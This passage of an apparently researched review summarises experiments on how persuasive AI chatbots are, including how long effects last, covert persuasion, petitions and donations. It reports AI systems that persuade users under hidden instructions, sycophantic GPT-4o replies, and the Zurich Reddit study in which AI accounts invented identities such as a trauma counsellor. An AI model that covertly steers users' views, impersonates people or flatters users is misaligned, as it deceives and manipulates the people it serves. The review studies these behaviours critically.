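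A more repetitive style may have contributed. A later Claude model counted 5.3 repetitive rhetorical features per conversation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.1 for people, though simpler measures of repeated words showed much smaller differences. Either way, we can't conclude from this result that long political conversations become less persuasive. The persuaders argued for the wrong answer about half the time, and the quiz taker sometimes knew it was wrong, whereas someone discussing a political issue such as fuel duty will rarely catch a chatbot in an obvious mistake.

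Arguing back also affects the chatbot. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, had 266 people either read a statement or debate a controversial topic with a chatbot that took a side. The participants' opinions barely moved, but the chatbot's stance moved substantially towards theirs. Both sides shifted more when the chatbot had personal information about the participant, and shifts were most common in turns where participants told personal stories. If a chatbot gives ground, it argues less strongly in later turns than in earlier ones, which is another reason not to count each turn as the same amount of persuasion.

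Other models have reacted to objections in the opposite way. MIT Sloan describes a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried to check a language model's suggestions for a business case. The harder they challenged it, the more firmly it defended its original answer. How a model responds to disagreement probably depends on its training, its instructions and whether the disagreement is about an opinion or the model's own earlier work.

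### A spoken conversation without an instruction to persuade

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers had told the chatbot to persuade. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, left that instruction out. Their 616 British participants rated feminism on a scale from 0 (it had not gone far enough) to 10 (it had gone too far). Most then spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes and could interrupt it, as in a phone call. In two conditions GPT-4o had to maintain one of these positions if it was tenable, and in a third it had no assigned position. A control group recorded a short statement of their own views.

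| GPT-4o's assigned position | Shift relative to the control group | Conversations in which GPT-4o offered new evidence | Conversations in which it addressed the person's stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not gone far enough | 0.96 towards "not far enough" | 98% | 85% |
| None | 0.37 towards "not far enough" | 73% | 74% |
| Gone too far | 0.38 towards "too far" | 88% | 52% |

On a 100-point scale, these shifts would be 9.6, 3.7 and 3.8 points. The largest is about the size of the average effect in the British study, where the chatbots were trying to persuade. GPT-4o moved people towards the view that feminism has further to go, even though it had no position to defend. Frantzi and colleagues attribute this to a leaning in the model. People may also have been more willing to express a socially approved opinion after discussing the subject with a person or a chatbot. The control group would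 have felt less pressure to do so, because they spoke only into a recorder.

GPT-4o handled disagreement very differently depending on which position it argued. When it had to argue that feminism has gone too far, it addressed the reasons of 92 per cent of the people who already agreed but only 24.5 per cent of those who did not. It also changed the subject in 55 per cent of these conversations, about twice as often as in the others. This fits the evidence that persuasion depends on having something informative to say. But good arguments for that position may be harder to find, and we can't tell from one topic whether that or a leaning in the model explains the difference.

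The researchers also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether each conversation was sycophantic, meaning that GPT-4o supported the user's opinion or softened its objections until they no longer challenged it. Gemini rated 87 to 98 per cent of conversations as sycophantic, depending on the condition. People whose conversations were sycophantic felt that GPT-4o agreed with them more, enjoyed the conversation more and found it more persuasive, but their opinions did not move measurably further than other people's. The association between sycophancy and opinion change also did not depend significantly on people's initial opinions, as it would have if flattery had pushed supporters and critics of feminism further apart.

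This is weaker evidence against an effect of sycophancy than it may seem. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations contained no sycophancy, so Frantzi and colleagues had few cases for comparison. Their estimate is compatible with an effect of about half a point in either direction on the 11-point scale, which is larger than the whole shift in the condition with no assigned position. A better test would have all the chatbots make the same case, but randomly instruct some to agree warmly and others to disagree openly.

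## Follow-ups and repeated conversations over weeks and months

Most researchers ask for people's opinions within minutes of a conversation, but a campaigner needs any change in opinion to last until people vote, which may be months away. If the change fades, further conversations might renew it. If each conversation also added to what remained of the previous one's effect, a chatbot that someone used every week could end up influencing them far more than a single conversation would. Follow-up surveys show how quickly the effect of one conversation fades, but testing whether these effects add up requires an experiment in which some people have more conversations than others.

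### How long one conversation's effect lasts

In the large British study, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again one month after they had talked to GPT-4o. In the two sets of conversations, 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained. At those rates, a conversation that moved people by 9 points would leave a change of 3 or 4 points after a month.

Lin and colleagues contacted participants in their US election experiment more than a month after the conversation. They wanted to know how much of each person's immediate change was still there. If T₀, T₁ and T₂ are a person's ratings before the conversation, right after it and at the follow-up, they fitted the equation

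T₂ − T₀ = a + b(T₁ − T₀) + cT₀

The value b measures how much of the immediate change lasted, with 1 meaning all of it and 0 meaning none. For candidate preference, b was 0.34 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.23 to 0.44), so slightly more than a third of the effect persisted, according to the paper's supplement.

With this method, random variation in people's answers can look like lasting persuasion. Suppose a woman's settled view is 60, but she carelessly answers 55 the first time and 60 both times after that. Her ratings would look like a 5-point change that lasted completely, even though the chatbot did nothing. Including T₀ in the equation does not solve the problem. If every rating were a settled opinion plus an independent random error, and the errors made up a tenth of the variance, b would be about 0.47 even if the chatbots had persuaded nobody. Lin and colleagues support their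 method with simulations, but the simulations don't include such errors in the first two ratings.

Comparing people randomly assigned to a pro-Harris or a pro-Trump chatbot avoids this problem. By that comparison, 26 per cent of the effect on candidate preference remained at the follow-up, but this was not significantly different from zero. The results for voting intentions show how imprecise the follow-up was. The pro-Harris chatbot initially raised Harris's share of the intended vote by 3.1 percentage points relative to the pro-Trump one, and the difference was still 3.0 points at the follow-up. The effect on Trump's share fell from 2.2 points to almost zero. There is no obvious reason for one effect to last and the other to disappear, so chance is the most likely explanation.

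Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found a somewhat slower decline in a side experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced account. The favourable chatbot improved opinions of social media by 0.168 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. Three weeks later, 60 per cent of that effect (0.101 standard deviations) remained. Both estimates have standard errors of about 0.04, so the true share could be much higher or lower.

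These estimates suggest that roughly a quarter to a half of a typical effect lasts for a month. Reductions in conspiracy beliefs may last longer, since they had not measurably faded two months after the debunking conversations.

### Five to ten months later

The longest follow-up comes from the contest between AI and expert human persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone the persuaders had talked to. Of the 4,055 people in the three opinion studies, 2,782 rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten).

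| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation (points) | Effect at follow-up (points) | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

AI's effect was still detectable, and its lead over human persuaders had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4). AI kept 14 per cent of its effect and human persuaders kept 5 per cent, but this is not good evidence that AI's influence lasts better, because the intervals overlap widely (3 to 26 per cent for AI and 0 to 26 per cent for humans).

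The 1.9 points that remained after ten months are hard to attribute to participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear, because few people would remember which answer the researchers wanted. But the follow-up cannot show how much of the 11 points that disappeared was ever a sincere change of opinion.

The result also suggests that the loss slows down. In the earlier British study, roughly 40 per cent of the effect remained after one month. If 40 per cent of the remaining effect survived each further month, 1 per cent would be left after five months, the shortest gap, and 0.01 per cent after ten. Out of 12.9 points, that is 0.13 points and about a thousandth of a point, both below the lower limit of the confidence interval. If instead 40 per cent survived the first month and 14 per cent survived ten, the effect shrank by an average of only about 11 per cent a month over the last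 nine months.

That calculation combines two studies that differed in their models, issues and participants. A steady loss of 18 per cent of the remaining effect each month would also leave 14 per cent after ten months. The loss may therefore never have slowed, if the effects of the newer conversations faded at that rate from the start, perhaps because those conversations contained more information. Questioning the same people after one, three and ten months would show whether the loss slows.

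An average also doesn't show how the lasting change was distributed. The 14 per cent could mean that everyone kept about a seventh of their shift, or that one person in seven kept all of it and the rest returned to their old opinions. The second would matter more to a campaigner, because a few thoroughly persuaded people may change their vote, while a 2-point drift across the whole population changes hardly any votes.

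### How dropout can distort a follow-up

About 31 per cent of participants did not return for the September 2026 survey, and 16 per cent did not return in the US election experiment. Their absence biases the results if it is related to whether their changes of opinion lasted.

Suppose a chatbot shifts the opinions of 100 people by 10 points each. Ten months later, half have kept the change and half have lost it, so the average remaining effect is 5 points. Those who kept the change find the subject more interesting, and 80 per cent of them answer the follow-up survey, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The researchers hear from 40 people who kept the change and 20 who lost it, and estimate an effect of 6.7 points. If those who kept the change were instead embarrassed and less likely to answer than the others, the estimate would be too low.

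Equal return rates do not rule this out. In the example, 60 of the 100 people return, and the same number might well return in a control group of 100. Hackenburg and colleagues found equal return rates after AI and human conversations, and AI kept its lead when they reweighted the data and made pessimistic assumptions about differences in dropout. The people who returned had initially changed their opinions about as much as the full sample had, which is reassuring, but the others' later opinions remain unknown.

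Lin and colleagues tested a more pessimistic assumption, that everyone who didn't return had gone back to their original opinion. That reduced their estimate of how much of the effect persisted from about a third to a quarter. The same assumption would reduce the 1.9 points left after the AI conversations to about 1.3.

### Whether repeated conversations add up

If every conversation has an immediate effect E, and a share r of the accumulated effect survives until the next one, the total right after the nth conversation is

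E(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = E(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

If someone had one conversation a month, each shifting their view by 9 points, and 40 per cent of the accumulated shift lasted until the next conversation, the total shift would level off at 15 points. It would already reach 12.6 points after the second conversation and 14.0 after the third.

The formula assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first. It might work less well, because the chatbot has already used its best facts and persuaded the people it could. People can also learn to discount a persuader, as quiz takers did with Claude's misleading advice in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. But someone who has come to trust a chatbot may resist it less. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question. Many of their participants had several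 conversations, but within each study these were on different issues.

Velez and colleagues came closest to an answer, with a chatbot that people used for three months. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and built an assistant resembling ChatGPT, with web search and voice. People who already used AI could bring a summary of their preferences and instructions from their old assistant, so the new one knew something about them. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the next eight weeks:

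- In one group, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- Another group used the same assistant without those instructions.
- A third group also used the ordinary assistant, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income with a different chatbot in the final survey.

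Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.000 to 0.069), compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a scale from 0 to 100, these shifts would be about 1 and 12 points.

The effect also showed no sign of building up during the treatment. Across the seven weekly surveys that covered basic income, the estimate stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 standard deviations, with no clear trend. If the effect had grown by 0.01 a week, it would have reached about 0.07 by the seventh survey, more than three standard errors above zero.

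This is strong evidence against one kind of repetition, the occasional remark in a conversation about something else. The assistant could raise basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. Four in ten people never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to give it more chances to come up. It came up in an average of 3.0 conversations for people whose assistant favoured basic income, and 1.8 for those whose assistant opposed it. The assistant's remarks about basic income totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open conversation.

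More exposure did not increase persuasion within that range. The researchers used conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings each participant would give the assistant. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.9 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.8, but opinions moved no further in the first group than in the second. A single full conversation had a large effect in the same population, so two or three passing remarks seem to be a weak substitute for one.

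Part of the tenfold gap comes from timing. The final survey measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas many people had last heard about basic income days or weeks earlier. The covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had given the assistant an opening in the final 24 hours, and 0.059 among those who had done so in the final week. Fading would produce this pattern, but people who talk about money just before a survey may also differ from others in other ways. If 40 per cent of the open conversation's effect lasted a month, 0.14 standard deviations would remain, about four times the covert effect instead of ten. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how well the larger effect lasted.

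To test directly whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate, researchers would randomly assign people to one or four full conversations about the same policy, then ask for their opinion the same number of days after the last one. Detecting a 1-point difference would again take about 2,260 people per group, so if 30 per cent dropped out before the follow-up, the researchers would need to start with about 3,200 in each.

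### Four weekly conversations in Italy

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes a study led from the University of Trento in which 770 Italian adults talked to a chatbot once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Each person kept the same topic and the same model, which was GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a model from DeepSeek or Mistral. The 3,080 conversations had ten turns each, for a total of 61,600 messages.

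In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) emphasise how stable people's convictions were. After each conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they were of their initial arguments. Those who began highly convinced mostly stayed so, and people rarely jumped from one end of the scale to the other. Their ratings of how much the conversation had changed their opinion varied more. People who trusted language models tended to report more change, as did those who were more agreeable, more extraverted or fonder of thinking.

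The study did not measure opinions on the issue before and after the conversations, so it can't show how much anyone's views changed. Its question about conviction is also ambiguous. Participants opened every weekly session with at least 50 words of their own, so by the fourth week "your initial arguments" could mean the ones from that day or from the first week. Someone whose views had gradually changed could be as convinced of her new arguments as she had been of her old ones.

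The study also had no group without a chatbot, and its chatbots had no side to argue for. The researchers told them to point out fallacies in the person's arguments, keep replies to about 100 words and not let the person change the subject. The interface encouraged participants to challenge what the chatbot wrote. Stable convictions under these conditions are weak evidence about the effect of a chatbot that spends four weeks trying to persuade someone. Dropout is also a concern, since only 29 per cent of the 2,644 people who registered are in the final dataset.

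The title's claim that models persuade "only" susceptible people therefore goes beyond the evidence. People who trust AI may be easier to persuade, or they may just be more willing to say that a chatbot influenced them.

### Closeness, trust and reliance

People can grow attached to a chatbot, come to trust what it tells them or come to rely on its advice without changing their opinions. For example, a man might consult a chatbot every evening about a quarrel with his sister, feel understood and do what it suggests, and still oppose a higher fuel duty.

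Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied these changes in a randomised trial at Google DeepMind. In the trial, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot remembered summaries of their earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information. The researchers measured closeness, reliance, willingness to disclose personal matters and willingness to take advice. They did not measure opinions on political or factual issues.

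People felt closer to the chatbot with each session and rated it as more competent and useful, but closeness grew just as fast without personal information. Personalisation also didn't make people accept more impossible suggestions in a test of overreliance. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted somewhat more of the plausible suggestions, but that result comes from an exploratory analysis without correction for multiple tests. All three groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't separate the effect of the conversations from that of answering the same questions every day.

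Personalisation initially made people less willing to follow the chatbot's advice, even when the chatbot was the version with a memory, which had nothing to remember on the first day. That version had the same instructions on how to personalise its replies as the version with a profile, so people were probably reacting to its manner. Personal references also made a neutral assistant less persuasive in the flood-barrier experiment. Willingness to follow the chatbot's advice later rose in all three groups, and fastest among people whose chatbot had a profile.

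Akbulut and colleagues also describe a 2025 trial by Kirk and colleagues of chatbots that behaved as though they wanted a relationship with the user. This behaviour had some effect on attachment. Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations led people to see it more as a friend than as a tool, but did not make it more appealing or affect their emotional health. These outcomes, too, concern the relationship with the chatbot, and do not show whether an attached user is easier to persuade.

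Velez and colleagues found that average trust in their assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks. Its later covert persuasion shifted opinions by an estimated 0.060 standard deviations among people who trusted the assistant and 0.021 among those who did not, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Familiarity was not necessary for persuasion, because the large effect came from a chatbot that people had never used before. To find out whether familiarity helps, researchers could have the same chatbot openly argue the same case to people who had used it for a month and to people using it for the first time.

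## Experiments that measure signatures and donations

A woman who comes to favour higher fuel duty after talking to a chatbot can record her opinion in a survey by moving a slider. To sign a petition for it, she has to give a campaign group her name and email address, and she may not bother. Caffier and colleagues point out that stating a belief in an anonymous survey often has no consequences, whereas acting on it usually does. Even people who intend to act often don't. In planning the Hong Kong trial described in *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) assumed that only half of those who intended to get the vaccine would do so.

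People can also act without changing their opinion. Someone may support a cause for years but never sign a petition because nobody asked them to. *Effectiveness, Usability, and Acceptability of ChatGPT With Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a small study of a flu-vaccine chatbot for older adults, found no change in users' attitudes to the vaccine. Yet 33 per cent of users got vaccinated, compared with 14 per cent of people in another group. The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, so the chatbot may not have caused the difference, but a survey of attitudes alone would not have shown it.

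### Real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured opinions and actions in the same experiments. Its two studies, in September 2025 and March 2026, included 14,779 British adults. Each study used eight real petitions from campaigning organisations, on subjects such as nuclear war, the treatment of pigs and the voting system. The chatbots ran on leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4 and, in the second study, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

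Participants rated their support for a petition and for the organisation behind it, then talked to a chatbot for about seven minutes. The researchers had told the chatbot to persuade participants to sign without revealing that aim. A control group chatted about a neutral topic such as recycling. Everyone could then sign the petition by entering their name and email address on a separate website and agreeing to receive updates from the organisation. The researchers counted as signers only people who completed every step.

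The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. In the first study, people also donated an extra 4.9 per cent of their bonus to the organisation, or about 8 pence, and were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave money raised for it in place rather than redirect it to another charity. In a tedious task where each mouse click raised 3 pence, people made only 2.3 more clicks out of a possible 100, and this gain was no longer significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

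In the second study, a large change in signing accompanied a rise of only 0.15 standard deviations in average support for the petitions. That would be 3 points on a 100-point scale if answers had a standard deviation of 20 points. Some people may have signed to please the chatbot or the researchers, and giving an email address is a small sacrifice, but a campaign group still gains their signatures.

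### Whether the same chatbots change opinions and actions

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the chatbots that change opinions most also collect the most signatures. Such a link would let researchers use opinions as a guide to behaviour. The first study compared 15 conditions, which combined five models with three types of instruction. The correlation between a condition's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05. In the second study, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies.

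These correlations are very imprecise, because each condition counts as a single observation. To estimate the uncertainty, we can convert a correlation r from n conditions to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). Converting back gives 95 per cent confidence intervals of −0.47 to 0.55 for the first study and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. Both intervals include a fairly strong positive relationship as well as none at all. Random error in each condition's results also pulls the correlations towards zero. Each condition in the first study had only about 430 people, so the standard error of its signing rate could be as high as 2.4 points.

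Participants' ratings of how much they had learned are better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things. In the first study, conditions in which people felt they had learned more had larger effects on support for the petition (r = 0.87) but not on signing it (r = −0.15). The intervals, calculated with the same formula, are 0.65 to 0.96 and −0.61 to 0.39, and do not overlap. The correlations in the second study were similar, at 0.85 and −0.16.

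The instruction to provide information about the issue also increased support for the petition more than random instructions did, without increasing signing more. In the first study, it raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200. It raised signing by about 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the random instructions.

### Eight ways to ask for a signature

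The second study compared eight strategies, each tested on about 1,000 people. The table shows how much each strategy raised the share of people who signed. Four of the strategies had effects between those of the third-best and the worst.

| Strategy | What the chatbot tried to do | Rise in signing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Choose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
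| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Get the person to imagine regretting having done nothing | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Information about impact | Give evidence of what individual actions achieve | 16.2 to 20.6 |
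| Information about the issue | Give facts and expert findings about the cause | 16.2 |

Information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but was the worst for collecting signatures. Its signature rate was about 4 points below the average for the other seven strategies, and with these sample sizes the margin of error on that gap is at most 3.3 points. The order at the top of the table is less certain, because the combined strategy's 2.5-point lead over implementation intentions could easily be chance.

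The choice of strategy mattered much less for signing than for opinions. The worst strategy for signing had two-thirds of the effect of the best, while effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. Most of the effect on signing may have come from what all eight chatbots did, which was to spend several minutes on one cause and try to get a signature. The control group had the same opportunity to sign but had been talking about something else. Adding a chatbot that only described the petition and asked people to sign would show how much the strategies themselves contributed.

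### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing persuasion, which changes the minds of unconvinced people, from mobilisation, which gets supporters to act. In exploratory analyses, the chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, but increased signing mainly among those who had. A check suggested that supporters' opinions changed less not just because their ratings had little room to rise.

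Suppose one chatbot uses a fact-filled conversation to move 50 opponents of a petition from 2 to 4 on the 7-point scale. That makes them neutral, so none of them signs. Another chatbot talks to 50 supporters and gets 15 of them to sign on the spot without changing anyone's rating. Researchers would find an effect only from the first chatbot if they surveyed opinions, and only from the second if they counted signatures.

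Under this explanation, a person's opinion still seems to affect whether she acts, because the people the chatbots could get to sign were supporters. If a chatbot persuaded opponents, a later appeal might get them to act, but the experiments recorded signatures only at the end of one conversation.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) also found that effects on beliefs and actions can differ. In nine studies at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, participants either talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read cards with one-sided arguments. On public policy, the conversations changed more people's beliefs than the cards did and made more people willing to sign a petition, but did not increase donations. On health, some conversations changed beliefs about food supplements without affecting what people did.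 On investment, they changed both beliefs and people's willingness to stake a bonus.

The petitions and charities in that research were fictitious, although participants did not know this, and no one actually signed anything. The comparison group also read persuasive material, so the lack of an effect on donations means only that conversation had no detectable advantage over the cards. The researchers also checked the policy conversations for manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Some techniques were associated with more belief change and others with less, but none was significantly associated with behaviour.

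### Donations to Save the Children

Hackenburg and colleagues ended their comparison of AI and expert human persuaders with a fundraising test. They recruited 18 professionals from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They compared these fundraisers with Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. After a typed conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

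Compared with a control group that discussed a non-political topic, people gave 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI (95 per cent confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0) and 6.6 pence more after talking to a fundraiser (1.5 to 11.6). The difference between the AI and the fundraiser was therefore 14.7 pence, or 14.7 per cent of the bonus (11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI, and those who gave donated about 13 pence more on average.

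The researchers gave the AI only one strategy, explaining the impact of donations, so the experiment does not show that this strategy made it effective. People rated the AI above the fundraisers on all seven mechanisms that might encourage giving. Its lead was largest for helping them plan to act, which was not the strategy in its instructions. The ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

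About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and asked again. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on this new decision. People who had talked to the AI gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to a fundraiser, with an interval from 2.2 pence less to 5.0 pence more. A large lasting advantage is unlikely, but a small one is possible. After a median of ten months, 14 per cent of the AI's effect on opinions remained. If the same share of its lead over the fundraisers in donations had remained, that lead would be about 2 pence, well within the interval. The result is therefore not evidence that effects on giving fade faster than effects on opinions.

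If the persuasive effect fades, that also matters less to a fundraiser than to an election campaigner, because Save the Children keeps a donation even if the donor loses interest the next day. But a charity that wants monthly donations needs the effect to last.

### Choosing between options

Some studies ask people to choose between options rather than give something up. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of a set of e-books as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose one to keep. With an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent of people chose one. A similar share, 26.8 per cent, did so with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, compared with 61.2 per cent with a chatbot that promoted them.

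Participants could then exchange their book for a dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. The persuasive chatbot had changed which book people picked, but had not made them noticeably more willing to give up the dollar to keep it.

Facts about an issue may also be more useful when people choose between options than when they decide whether to act. White, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, asked 1,952 people to divide a dollar between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which charity evaluators rate as highly effective. A conversation with a chatbot increased donations to the foundation by 46.6 per cent, and a static message increased them by 28.7 per cent. These are relative increases, so they are not directly comparable with the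 percentage-point figures in the petition studies.

The experiment compared a personalised conversation with a static message, so the advantage could have come from the conversation itself rather than from the personalisation that the title credits. *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, a preprint, appears to describe the same experiment and reports almost identical results, but presents it as a test of whether people respond to compelling evidence.

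### What carries over to personalisation and style

In the British political conversations, using personal data made AI slightly more persuasive and providing information helped more, but both effects were on opinions. The petition experiments give a direct reason to doubt that the benefit of providing information carries over to signing, at least when the information is about the issue. They also weaken the case against styles that did poorly in opinion studies. For example, an appeal to moral outrage collected at least as many signatures as facts about the issue did. But that appeal also included vivid stories and talk of injustice, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of moral words on their own.

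There is very little evidence on whether personalisation matters more or less for behaviour than for opinions. The petition experiments, the Save the Children contest, the DeepMind studies and the book experiment did not vary it. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, a trial in China, compared a chatbot with usual care. After two weeks, 7.1 per cent of parents in the chatbot group had obtained or booked the vaccine for their daughters, compared with 1.8 per cent of those receiving usual care, but this comparison does not separate the effect of personalisation from the chatbot's other effects.

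Only the donation experiments by Caffier and colleagues isolated the effect of personalisation. They used short written appeals and found that personalised appeals had a small advantage over generic ones in one study and none in the other. How persuasive people found an appeal correlated only moderately with how much they donated (0.34 in the first study and 0.38 in the second).

Testing whether personalisation makes a chatbot better at getting people to sign petitions would require a very large experiment. If personal data made the chatbot 5 per cent more effective, as they did for opinions, the 19.7-point rise in signing would become about 20.7. When about half of people sign, detecting that extra point would take about 39,000 people in each group, without adjusting for their earlier support. Detecting a 2-point gain would take 9,800 in each group.

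Tailoring might achieve more if it addressed what stops a person from acting. Wang and colleagues tried this with 374 people aged 65 or over, using a chatbot that ran mostly on fixed rules. People who did not intend to get the pneumococcal vaccine saw a video about the dangers of the disease. Those who intended to get it at some point saw a video about its safety, and those ready to get it within a month received details of nearby hospitals and chose a time and place. By the final survey, 29.4 per cent of the tailored group had been vaccinated, compared with 18.7 per cent of a group that received standard videos. Everyone counted as vaccinated had sent in a receipt. But the tailored chatbot also answered questions immediately, while people in the other group had to wait for staff, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from tailoring.

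## Evidence from outside paid experiments

In nearly all the studies so far, researchers paid people to read what a persuader wrote, and usually to answer it. A woman who discusses fuel duty with a chatbot for ten minutes in a survey might ignore the same chatbot if it sent her a text message. AI's influence outside surveys therefore depends on how many people give it their attention as well as how persuasive it is. Researchers can learn more about attention than about persuasion from everyday settings, because they can rarely randomise what people see there or ask for their opinions afterwards.

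### A secret experiment on ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, where the mark for a reply that changes someone's mind is called a delta. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, describe the method and analyse the 1,532 replies that the forum's moderators later released. The team used three kinds of reply:

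- Generic replies, which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 405B wrote without personal data.
- Personalised replies by the same models. Another language model first read the person's posting history and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
- "Community aligned" replies from a version of GPT-4o that the team had fine-tuned on past replies that earned deltas.

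For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, a judge model picked one through a tournament, and an account that looked human posted that reply after a random delay.

According to the team's draft, people awarded deltas to about 18 per cent of the personalised replies, 17 per cent of the generic ones and 9 per cent of the community-aligned ones, compared with about 3 per cent of replies by ordinary users. Even if all 1,532 replies counted and were split equally among the three kinds, the 1-point gap between personalised and generic replies would have a margin of error of almost 5 points. The results therefore show no sign that personal data helped much, but they are also consistent with a modest benefit. People who post on ChangeMyView also explain the reasons for their views, so even a generic reply could address those reasons.

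The sixfold advantage over ordinary users is harder to interpret. Each AI reply had been selected from 16 candidates, while the human replies include hasty ones. Many AI replies also relied on invented personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the replies, and 43 per cent were labelled as claiming some identity in the first person and 65 per cent as appealing to personal experience. An honest chatbot could not make such claims, and nobody knows how many deltas the claims earned.

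The same analysis found references to other people's identities in 46 per cent of replies. This figure does not measure how often the accounts used personal data, because it includes any mention of a relevant group, such as "teenagers" in a reply about mental health diagnoses. The released replies also aren't labelled by which of the three kinds they are, so outsiders can't compare the wording of personalised and generic replies.

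The team told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum's users on 26 April. The moderators objected that nobody had consented, that the forum bans undisclosed AI and that the team had profiled people from their posts. *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants and follow the platform's rules. A research-ethics specialist interviewed for Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) argued that the team should have asked the moderators first, as researchers ask a school's administration before they study its pupils. The specialist added that the trauma therapist persona probably took the study out of the low-risk category.

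Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university formally warned the lead researcher, and Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the researchers decided not to publish. No full paper therefore explains which posts the team excluded or how it calculated the human success rate, and nobody can recalculate the results because the replies aren't labelled. The draft is reasonable evidence that AI replies can earn deltas from people who don't know they are in a study. It also adds a little support to the finding that personal data make little difference, but it is too incomplete to show how much more persuasive AI is than people.

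### Persuasion techniques that nobody asked for

Most chatbots people use are not instructed to persuade, but they may still use persuasive techniques. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for these techniques in 6,000 simulated conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in *Spontaneous Persuasion*. They turned 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations into opening questions. A language model then played the user in one of 15 styles, such as argumentative, anecdotal or emotional. For comparison, the researchers told some of the chatbots to persuade and gave the others almost no instructions.

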